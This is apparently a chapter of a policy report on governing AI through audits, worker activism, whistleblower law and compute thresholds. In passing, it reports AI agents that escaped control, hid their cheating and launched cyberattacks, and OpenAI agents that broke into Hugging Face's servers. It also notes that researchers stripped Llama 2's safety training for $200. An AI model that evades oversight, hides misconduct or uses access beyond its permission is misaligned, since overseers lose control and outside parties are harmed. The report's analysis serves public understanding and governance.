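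Claims about training data are about as hard to check as they were in 2023, when no company let outsiders examine the data. The Illinois Act lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, and training data is not one of them. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had complied with the Act without learning whether it had trained a model on private messages. Outsiders also still cannot confirm that a company has no undisclosed training runs.

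The public will also know little about what developers do with unreleased models. Illinois will require large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Officials will be able to question companies about the summaries, but the summaries are exempt from freedom of information requests, as are reports of critical incidents. The state has until January 2029 to produce its first report on incidents, which will contain only anonymous, combined figures, so customers will not be able to use it to compare developers.

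Even the companies behind an AI agent may lack the evidence needed to check it. A business can build an agent on a software firm's platform, which runs on a model from OpenAI. The software firm cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues found this arrangement at HubSpot, whose platform leaves many safeguards to its customers. An audit of OpenAI would not show which permissions a customer had given its agent, and an audit of the customer would not show how the model behaves in unusual cases.

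## Can AI workers change what their employers and governments do?

An AI company's staff can see much of what it keeps from outside auditors, and the company still depends on their work. Since 2018, staff have changed company policy several times, mostly when the company had little to lose by giving in or when its executives wanted the same thing. Staff did not stop Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon. Experts who address governments have had more success getting them to discuss AI than getting them to restrict it.

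Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) gave an early account of AI workers' influence on their employers and governments. His "AI community" includes researchers, engineers, academics, graduate students, campaigners and some other technology workers, though he concentrated on company and university laboratories in the United States and Europe. He counted everything from private talks with officials to boycotts and strikes as activism, and included the founding of research centres. This broad definition makes successes easy to find, because a new centre counts as one even if no company or government changes what it does.

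### Six years of campaigns

Belfield surveyed campaigns from 2013 to 2019. The oldest opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in early 2013. By the end of that year, countries had agreed to consider the subject in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN forum that had already dealt with landmines and blinding lasers. In 2015, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter opposing these weapons. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology over a centre it ran with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and the institute soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons.

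Other campaigns promoted safety and ethics in general. More than 8,000 people signed a 2015 letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, and experts from the AI community later drafted ethics guidelines for the European Commission. Belfield's list of new institutions includes CFI, where he was an associate fellow, and OpenAI, whose staff have since organised against it. Few of these results tested anyone's power, since a company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a principle.

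The clearest test came at Google. In March 2018 news broke that the company was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles, and in October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. The next month 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end forced arbitration, which had kept full-time employees' complaints out of court.

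After winning one dispute, Google staff faced another in August 2018, when they learned of Dragonfly, a secret company project to build a censored search engine for China. Two employees who circulated a protest letter complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", because staff had to discover and fight each project separately. Employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote open letters about their companies' work with US immigration agencies, but Belfield reported no clear success in those campaigns.

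### Experts whom governments consult

Belfield explained these results in two ways. On the first account, AI researchers are an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy they want adopted. His main precedent, which Stix and Maas also used, is the influence of scientists on the 1972 anti-ballistic missile treaty. He took from the political scientist Mai'a Cross five conditions in which such experts tend to persuade:

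- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- The issue involves technical systems and respected data, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
- The experts act early, or while officials still treat the matter as technical.
- The experts are credible, and more united than their opponents.

The campaign against autonomous weapons met most of these conditions in 2013. The subject was new and technical, and the campaigners could often anticipate what each national delegation would do, which helps explain how they got it onto the UN agenda within a year. They had not won a ban by 2020, partly because armies had not yet used the weapons and so nobody could supply figures on the harm they did. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, but such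 resolutions do not bind governments.

Belfield expected the experts' influence to shrink as AI became more familiar and more partisan. Their access has grown instead, because AI agents that escaped control made the subject urgent again. On 23 September 2026 Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that agents had launched cyberattacks and hidden their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Three weeks later he and Geoffrey Hinton were among 400 scientists who called for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The experts have again put the subject on the agenda much faster than they have secured a decision, and Bengio doubted that governments would regulate in time (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*).

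### Workers whom employers need

In the other account, Belfield treats the same people as employees. Employees who object to a decision can leave, or stay and try to change it, options the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. How far an employer listens depends on bargaining power, which is the ability to impose losses on the other side for refusing to agree, and to avoid or absorb one's own. Belfield assessed five factors from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis's work on employers and unions.

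| Factor | Belfield's assessment in 2020 | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Favours staff: products need constant maintenance, and consumer brands fear public opinion | Little |
| Structure of bargaining | Favours employers: few staff have a union, and non-disclosure agreements restrict them even after they leave | New union laws, or legal and financial help for staff |
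| Technology of production | Favours staff: a company cannot run on a skeleton crew | A shift from research to routine implementation |
| Economic conditions | Favours staff: demand for specialists exceeds supply | More graduates, unless demand grows as fast |
| Commitment to collective action | Favours staff: many are willing to leave | A larger community with less in common |

Most of these factors favoured the Maven protesters. Google needed the public's goodwill, and its specialists could easily find other jobs. The same factors gave less support to the letters about immigration agencies. Salesforce, for example, sells mainly to organisations, and engineers with no training in AI could do much of the disputed work.

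The framework leaves out what the employer would lose by giving way. A Google executive reportedly told staff that the Maven contract was worth only $9 million. If 50 specialists threatened to quit and each would cost $1 million to replace, the employer would risk a $50 million loss. That is far more than the value of a $9 million contract, but only a small fraction of a $1 billion one.

Belfield concluded that future activism by AI workers would depend on a shared culture and scarce talent. Unity matters in both of his accounts, and scarcity gives workers more leverage when they threaten to leave because they are hard to replace. The culture came from a few conferences that everyone attended, free publication and a norm of responsibility. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.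 Scarcity was harder to establish, since estimates of the world's AI talent ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people. A larger workforce could weaken activism by making each person easier to replace and by bringing in people who had never shared the culture.

An analyst with ten factors to choose from can explain almost any outcome after the fact, so later disputes are a better test of the factors than the disputes Belfield selected.

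### OpenAI's staff against its board

Staff showed their power most dramatically at OpenAI in November 2023, though not in a protest for more safety. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, with a mostly new board.

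Belfield's bargaining account would predict this outcome, since the employees were scarce, almost unanimous, and able to move together to another employer. But Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, and many employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Belfield had imagined staff restraining management, but in this case staff sided with management and defeated the board that was supposed to restrain them both.

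In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter on the "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support open criticism. They also asked for an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and for companies not to punish people who go public after other channels fail.

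Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. The company dropped the threat after journalists revealed it. Public embarrassment seems to have influenced OpenAI more than its workers' scarce skills did, which fits Belfield's point about consumer brands. The letter's wider requests would take effect only if companies chose to grant them.

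### Military work at Google

The main gain from the Maven protest, Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, lasted less than seven years. Google removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that more than 600 employees had petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the deal. That was about a fifth of the number who signed the Maven letter.

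Belfield's paper opens with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advising AI researchers to "vote with their feet". Several of his own researchers did so in 2026. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner described his long campaign inside the company. He drafted a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts, had legal experts review it, and took his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. By his account, Google signed without evaluating the framework. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director had resigned over the contracts in June.

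Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google appeared to have no power to veto the Pentagon's use of its AI. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, the contract states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google replied that it reviews such contracts consistently against its AI principles and protects staff who raise concerns from retaliation.

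One reason for the failure is that the Pentagon had other suppliers. In an appendix, Belfield had described employees, management and government as "veto players", who must all agree before companies take on military AI. An employee veto works only if the government needs that particular company, or if staff everywhere refuse together. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google's staff therefore could not keep AI from the Pentagon by withholding their own labour.

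They had more success over the right to speak. DeepMind's contracts banned staff for life from criticising Google, and Liguori broke that rule when she resigned. Breese reported that in early November a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce it against former employees. Google had already changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but researchers wanted it to change the old ones too. They feared the clauses could silence warnings about AI, International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reported. Google loses much less by promising not to enforce a clause than by giving up a Pentagon contract, and the promise is easier to take back than a change to the employment contracts.

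The union drive could produce a more lasting result. On 12 November 2026, two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, for a ballot at Google DeepMind. About 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would qualify, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). A union official accused managers of treating earlier talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith. The law has also become more favourable to unions, as Belfield thought it might. According to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026), a new right of access to workplaces led Google to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices.

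Organisers want a right to refuse, on ethical grounds, projects such as technology that lets armies automate killing. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported Google's legal argument that staff may negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts the company accepts. That argument looks strong, because under British law a union that wins recognition through the committee can force the employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays but nothing else. Other topics are discussed only if the employer agrees, so staff could win the ballot and still have no say over military work.

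### Leaving and being dismissed

Other researchers resigned over what AI might do in future. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in a race to build self-improving models, according to AFP's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Within a week AFP (2026) reported resignations from several major companies, with similar warnings. Coxon said some colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and just tried to make their own work as safe as they could.

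Bengio responded on 8 October by urging people who put safety first to leave frontier companies. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work could conflict with the aim of releasing the next model. He acknowledged that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. He also invited them to join groups like LawZero, his own non-profit for building safe AI.

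His advice would work best if many people left together and the companies could not replace them. If only the most worried people leave, a company loses some skill but also its strongest internal critics, and the next protest letter has fewer signatures. Belfield counted willingness to leave as a strength because it makes a threat credible, but people who have already left can no longer make that threat.

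Workers who stay at AI companies also face risks. On 1 October news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three denied this in an open letter on 8 October and wrote that the company's communications about the case had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

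Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR as an evaluator after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details of the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

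Public evidence does not settle who is right. A company has to be able to protect secrets, but researchers who don't know which conversation led to three colleagues losing their jobs will probably be cautious in all of them. That would also make outside audits less useful, since auditors rely on staff who talk to them freely. OpenAI could do without three specialists in 2026, so they had less bargaining power than the 700 people it could not have survived losing in 2023.

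### Shares, automation and a divided community

Shares give employees a financial stake in projects they might oppose, and unsold shares make it expensive to leave or annoy the employer. Steinhorn partly blames stock options and high pay for the weakness of technology unions. In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% of workers elsewhere. Once employees have sold their shares, however, they may have enough money to resign. The timing of share sales may therefore matter as much as their value.

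Automation is a more serious problem for Belfield's argument. He considered that employers might find more graduates, but not that software might do the work. AI now writes most of the code at leading companies, so a strike by people who mainly write code would harm the employer less than it would have in 2020. People who choose research directions or judge results are harder to replace, and each may be more valuable than before because they direct so much automated work. Bargaining power may be shifting from a large staff to a small group, which an employer can more easily win over with money.

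DeepMind's organisers want a union before the company can claim that researchers are replaceable. They think they have leverage for now. Managers worry about people leaving, and Liguori argues that models such as Gemini and Claude need continuous maintenance and "cannot afford strikes". But Steinhorn interviewed only supporters of the union, and Liguori does not think a strike is close.

The community is also less united than the one Belfield described. Biddle (2026) pointed out in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori objected to what Google's technology does now, unlike the many researchers who quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American staff cared more about existential risk than about military contracts. Staff with these different concerns may not sign the same petition against a contract,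 but they share an interest in being free to criticise their employer, so speech clauses may be an easier basis for cooperation than any single project.

### What the law protects

Some of what the 2024 letter requested is now law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report either a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report, and developers cannot use contracts to stop them from reporting it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

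These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who works on electricity grids, as Liguori did, would not qualify. They apply only to reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to act. SB 53 therefore does not cover reports to the press or to outside evaluators such as METR, and it would not have protected Korbak for anything he told METR.

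European law protects more people. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and the AI Act as passed in 2024 extended it to breaches of the Act, starting in August 2026. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. But the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it offers little protection to people with Liguori's concerns.

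Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers workers in every industry and voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. The disclosure must concern something like a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A DeepMind engineer who thinks a lawful military contract is immoral may have no such thing to report, and would then have to rely on Google's promise not to enforce its clause.

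## Can AI be governed through the chips it runs on?

Governments can use chips to learn who is able to train the largest AI models, and in some cases to stop them from doing so. Chips are less useful for identifying which models are dangerous, and have become even less so since 2024, because developers now build some leading models with less compute than lawmakers expected.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes a detailed case for governing AI through hardware. Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Haydn Belfield of CFI led the work. Avin was the only author at CSER. Five others worked at OpenAI, which would have to obey many of the rules the report discusses. The authors disagreed about which measures, if any, governments should adopt, so the report is more a list of options than a programme.

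### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues compared these inputs, along with the finished model, on four properties that matter to a regulator.

Detectability is how easily an outsider can find something. Amazon announced a supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A unit of eight such chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the supercomputer needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. A site that size needs permits and a large power supply, and it is usually visible in satellite images. But the images don't show what the machines are calculating, and most large data centres mainly hold ordinary hardware.

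Excludability is the power to deny access. The owner of a chip can disconnect a user, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. But anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Quantifiability is how easily a regulator can measure something. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, but there is no comparable unit for a research team's talent. The fourth property, supply chain concentration, is high when only a few companies can make a product.

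| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the group's own judgement. The last column helps explain why Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to act before or during training. A thief can copy a finished model, or its developer can publish it, and each copy runs on so few chips that regulators have little hope of finding them all. A model can also do harm inside the company that built it, before any customer uses it. Rules about how people use AI would therefore come too late for the most severe risks.

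The group compared chips with uranium. Both are hard to produce and have peaceful and dangerous uses, and inspectors have tracked uranium for decades with serial numbers, export controls and site visits. Chips are easier to control in one way, because a single company makes some of the equipment for advanced chips, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border. The comparison fails most seriously once a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone who has the weights does not need to repeat the training, whereas someone with a bomb design still needs enriched uranium.

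### From lithography machines to cloud providers

Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They use extreme ultraviolet light and took decades and billions of dollars to develop. If one of their mirrors were the size of Germany, its largest flaw would be less than a tenth of a millimetre high, according to *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), a Verfassungsblog article by Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua.

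TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. A new factory costs around $10 billion and takes several years to build. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supplied 93% of DRAM, the main type of working memory. Factories then assemble, test and package the chips.

Nvidia designs chips, but other companies make them. Sastry and colleagues estimated that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for graphics processors in data centres. Belfield and Hua put its share of graphics processors at 20% and Intel's at 62%, probably because they counted all graphics processors, including the basic ones that Intel builds into chips for ordinary PCs. A regulator who used the broader market would greatly underestimate Nvidia's power over AI.

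Data centres are the next link in the supply chain. In 2022 Amazon had 32% of the cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 8%, while Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent dominated a largely separate market in China. Most AI developers rent chips from these companies or others like them. At the end of the chain, only a few dozen organisations train models near the frontier.

Rules for the AI chip supply chain can exempt almost all other computing, because AI chips for data centres made up roughly one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. The chain also gives unusual power to the few governments with authority over its main companies, though that power may not last. By 2023 a Chinese manufacturer was making fairly advanced chips for Huawei's phones, and each new restriction gives China another reason to build its own supply chain.

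### Finding, steering and stopping AI projects

Sastry and colleagues described three uses of control over chips, which they called visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI. One proposal would make cloud companies identify their largest customers and report very large computing jobs to a regulator, much as banks must know who their clients are. Cloud companies already bill by the hour for each chip, so they have much of this information. Another proposal is an international registry of AI chips. Each chip would carry a unique identifier, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, so that an auditor could check the registry against the chips in a data centre. Nobody has settled how to attach such an identifier cheaply and securely.

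*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published voluntarily in September 2026, includes figures on how the company divides its compute. A regulator would need the same figures from every developer.

Allocation means influencing who gets compute and what they use it for. A government could give researchers cheap computing to develop defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases before those threats arrive. This is the easiest proposal to start because several governments already fund computing for research, but it works only where there are enough skilled people to use the machines.

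A far more ambitious proposal is a compute reserve. A government or group of governments would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market price, then sell or lease them slowly enough to give society time to adapt. If a six-monthly review found that AI was advancing too fast, for example, the reserve might release half of the chips companies had ordered and keep the rest for another six months. Manufacturers would still be paid for every chip, so they would keep their incentive to build factories, which a production quota would weaken. But the reserve would need enormous sums up front, its stock would lose value as better chips appeared, and a few officials would control the pace of a whole industry.

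Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. To help prevent them, designers could limit communication between chips, so that each chip exchanged data at full speed with a fixed group and slowly with all others. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so this limit would make such training inefficient without affecting smaller jobs. Researchers would still need to determine how slow the outside connections should be.

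A stronger measure is a licence stored on the chip. A small secure processor would hold a digitally signed certificate that the regulator renews periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop when the certificate expired. Similar secure hardware could supply evidence for a developer's claims. Sastry and colleagues called such technical enforcement highly speculative, and its feasibility remained unproven.

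### Privacy, concentrated power and crude controls

Much of a person's life passes through computers, so monitoring them can expose private matters. Cloud customers also need assurance that nobody is copying their trade secrets. A regulator that knew the size and purpose of every large training run would be a prime target for spies, and even an employee who changed jobs could take valuable knowledge to a competitor. Badly protected reports to the regulator could also help dangerous technology spread.

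Concentrated power is the harder problem because better engineering cannot solve it. Sastry and colleagues discussed a system in which several parties would have to approve a risky training run before the chips would start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. This would prevent a reckless developer from acting alone, but any one of the parties could also block useful research. An oppressive government could use the same tools against its critics, and large companies might try to use them against smaller rivals.

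Many controls are also crude. An export ban applies to a whole country because officials cannot see what each buyer does with the chips, so it stops medical research along with weapons research. It also reduces affected manufacturers' income.

The group suggested five safeguards:

- leave out consumer devices, small-scale AI and computing unrelated to AI
- use technology that reveals as little private information as possible
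- restrict compute in advance only for harms too large to put right afterwards
- review the controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year
- build legal protections into the rules, such as judicial review and public reports.

Exempting small-scale computing protects privacy, but as AI becomes more efficient, unregulated computers will be able to do more of the things that justified the controls. Sastry and colleagues accepted this and concluded that controls on chips mostly delay the danger, and that society should use the delay to prepare defences. The strength of their case therefore depends on how well governments use that time.

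### Competition law and a British public cloud

Belfield and Hua examined the same supply chain through competition law. They argued that regulators had focused on data, online platforms and advertising and neglected the market for compute, where they thought abuses would be easier to prove and correct. A court could split a cloud company into two firms with similar data centres, but it could not split a research team the same way, because the researchers might leave.

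They discussed all four main areas of competition law. On abuse of dominance, they pointed to a US investigation of Amazon's cloud business, which could examine whether Amazon rewarded customers for buying only from it. On collusion, they warned that an agreement between chip companies on security features might shut out new firms if its terms were poor. On state aid, the European Chips Act would let governments cover the funding gap of a new chip factory for the first time, if the aid was necessary and proportionate.

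The clearest example in a 2023 workshop version of *Compute and Antitrust* is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, a British company whose designs many of Nvidia's competitors used. Nvidia promised to keep Arm neutral, but the European Commission found the promise inadequate, and American and British authorities also objected. Nvidia then dropped the deal. Since these markets are global, one determined regulator can often stop a merger.

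Competition policy and safety policy can conflict. The 2024 report, which Belfield helped to lead, relies on a concentrated supply chain because a regulator then has few companies to watch, but successful competition policy would increase their number. The conflict is more serious among makers of advanced chips than among cloud providers. With more chipmakers in more countries, any one of them could refuse to join a registry, whereas a law can require ten cloud companies to identify their customers almost as easily as three.

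In *Great British Cloud and BritGPT* (2023), written for the campaign group Labour for the Long Term, Belfield also called for a British public cloud and argued that Britain's industrial strategy for AI should build on the country's strengths. The 2024 report cites him on the danger of depending on foreign data centres, whose owners or governments might spy on users, raise prices or apply political pressure. Giving researchers credit to spend with Amazon or Microsoft is quicker than building a public cloud, but it strengthens the companies the country already depends on.

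Equitable Growth's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* adds the argument that a public cloud would give customers an alternative and set a baseline for fair prices. Neither argument shows that a public cloud would be good value. Britain would own the data centre but still depend on Nvidia for its chips.

British policy has been inconsistent. The Labour government scrapped a supercomputer its predecessor had promised, then promised a new one in its AI Opportunities Action Plan without giving its power, timetable or location, as The Stack reported. Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) found that Britain was sidelining competition policy whenever intervention seemed likely to deter foreign investors, and that public spending was entrenching dependence on overseas companies.

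### How a training threshold works

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Developers can estimate the figure before training begins, using a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the error.

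Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so this model's developer would have extra duties in Europe. The model would fall well short of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California's SB 53. The developer would have to train a model of the same size on about 42 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

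The total also depends on the model's design. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation. If 40 billion of the 400 billion were used for each token, the total would be 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below both thresholds.

The 10<sup>26</sup> figure became prominent through President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of models above that threshold to notify the government and share safety test results. The order set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because even a small one might help someone design a weapon. No publicly known model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> when Sastry and colleagues wrote their paper. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

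Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough compute for 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost at least $100 million, but their own assumptions imply about $520 million. They assumed a chip with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, used at 30% of that speed and rented for $5.60 an hour, which would take about 94 million chip-hours. The $100 million figure matches their estimate for GPT-4, which they thought had needed 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The correction strengthens their point that the rule would not affect students or small firms, but it also shows how much a company could spend on a model without reaching the threshold.

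### What a threshold can miss

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that requires 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will require 10<sup>25</sup> about 15 months from now.

Sastry and colleagues replied that although a given level of ability gets cheaper to reach, developers at the frontier spend the savings on still better models, so the most capable models should still need the most compute. A compute threshold would then cover the newest models, even if older abilities spread to models below it.

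Evidence from Anthropic has weakened that reply. In December 2026 the company's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The totals include reinforcement learning after the main training run, so its omission does not explain the low figures, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A reader replied there that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded that threshold, which is consistent with "most".

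Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models, and that doing so had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than a request for rules that would mainly burden others.

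Lowering the threshold would work for a time, but at Ho and colleagues' rate, about 15 months of progress would offset a tenfold cut. The disclosure also shows that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, which is a problem for estimates based on public information. Sastry and colleagues had recommended such estimates as a first step towards visibility.

Smaller training runs are also easier to hide. At the chip speeds given in the 2024 report, 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days require about 43,000 chips and 55 megawatts. A run one-tenth that size would need 4,300 chips and 5.5 megawatts, a load that would be much harder to pick out among ordinary industrial sites. This is why backslashN called the news bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters.

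Compute still matters. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and McCandlish wanted policy to consider a model's abilities and the speed of AI-driven research as well as the size of single training runs. A company needs chips for thousands of experiments before it can train one efficient model. Its total stock of chips may therefore be a better guide to its prospects than the size of its largest run. This is a reason to prefer registries and customer checks to thresholds.

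The price of using AI models has fallen even faster than training requirements. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. These figures don't measure how much compute training took, but they show how quickly an ability can spread from a few rich users to almost anyone. A delay may therefore gain little time.

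Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is another way to stay under a compute threshold. Training a small model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes only about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a hundredth of the European threshold. The large model can still fall above the threshold, and rules can then require its developer to guard against copying. That helps little if the developer has published the weights or if the copier is in another country. Changing a model after training can take even less computation. Researchers used $200 and one graphics processor to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had released.

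A developer can also improve results by using more compute when a model runs, such as by having it reason for longer or by choosing the best of many answers. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Our 400-billion-parameter model would therefore use 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations on a very long answer of 100,000 tokens, and 450 million such answers would take as much compute as training the model did. No regulator could find a single user by the compute involved. But a service for millions of people needs data centres, where cloud companies could report it, so control over chips works better against mass use than against one dangerous request.

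Some specialised models need little compute at any stage. AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of proteins better than people can, and it was trained with fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Sastry and colleagues conceded that a dangerous model trained with so little compute would need other kinds of regulation.

More generally, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed thresholds were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Small models often beat larger, older ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, outperformed Falcon with 180 billion. By the formula above, training Llama on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and training Falcon on 3.5 trillion took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>,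 so the better model used about a fifth of the compute. Hooker suggested adjusting thresholds as models change and using an index that combines several measures of risk.

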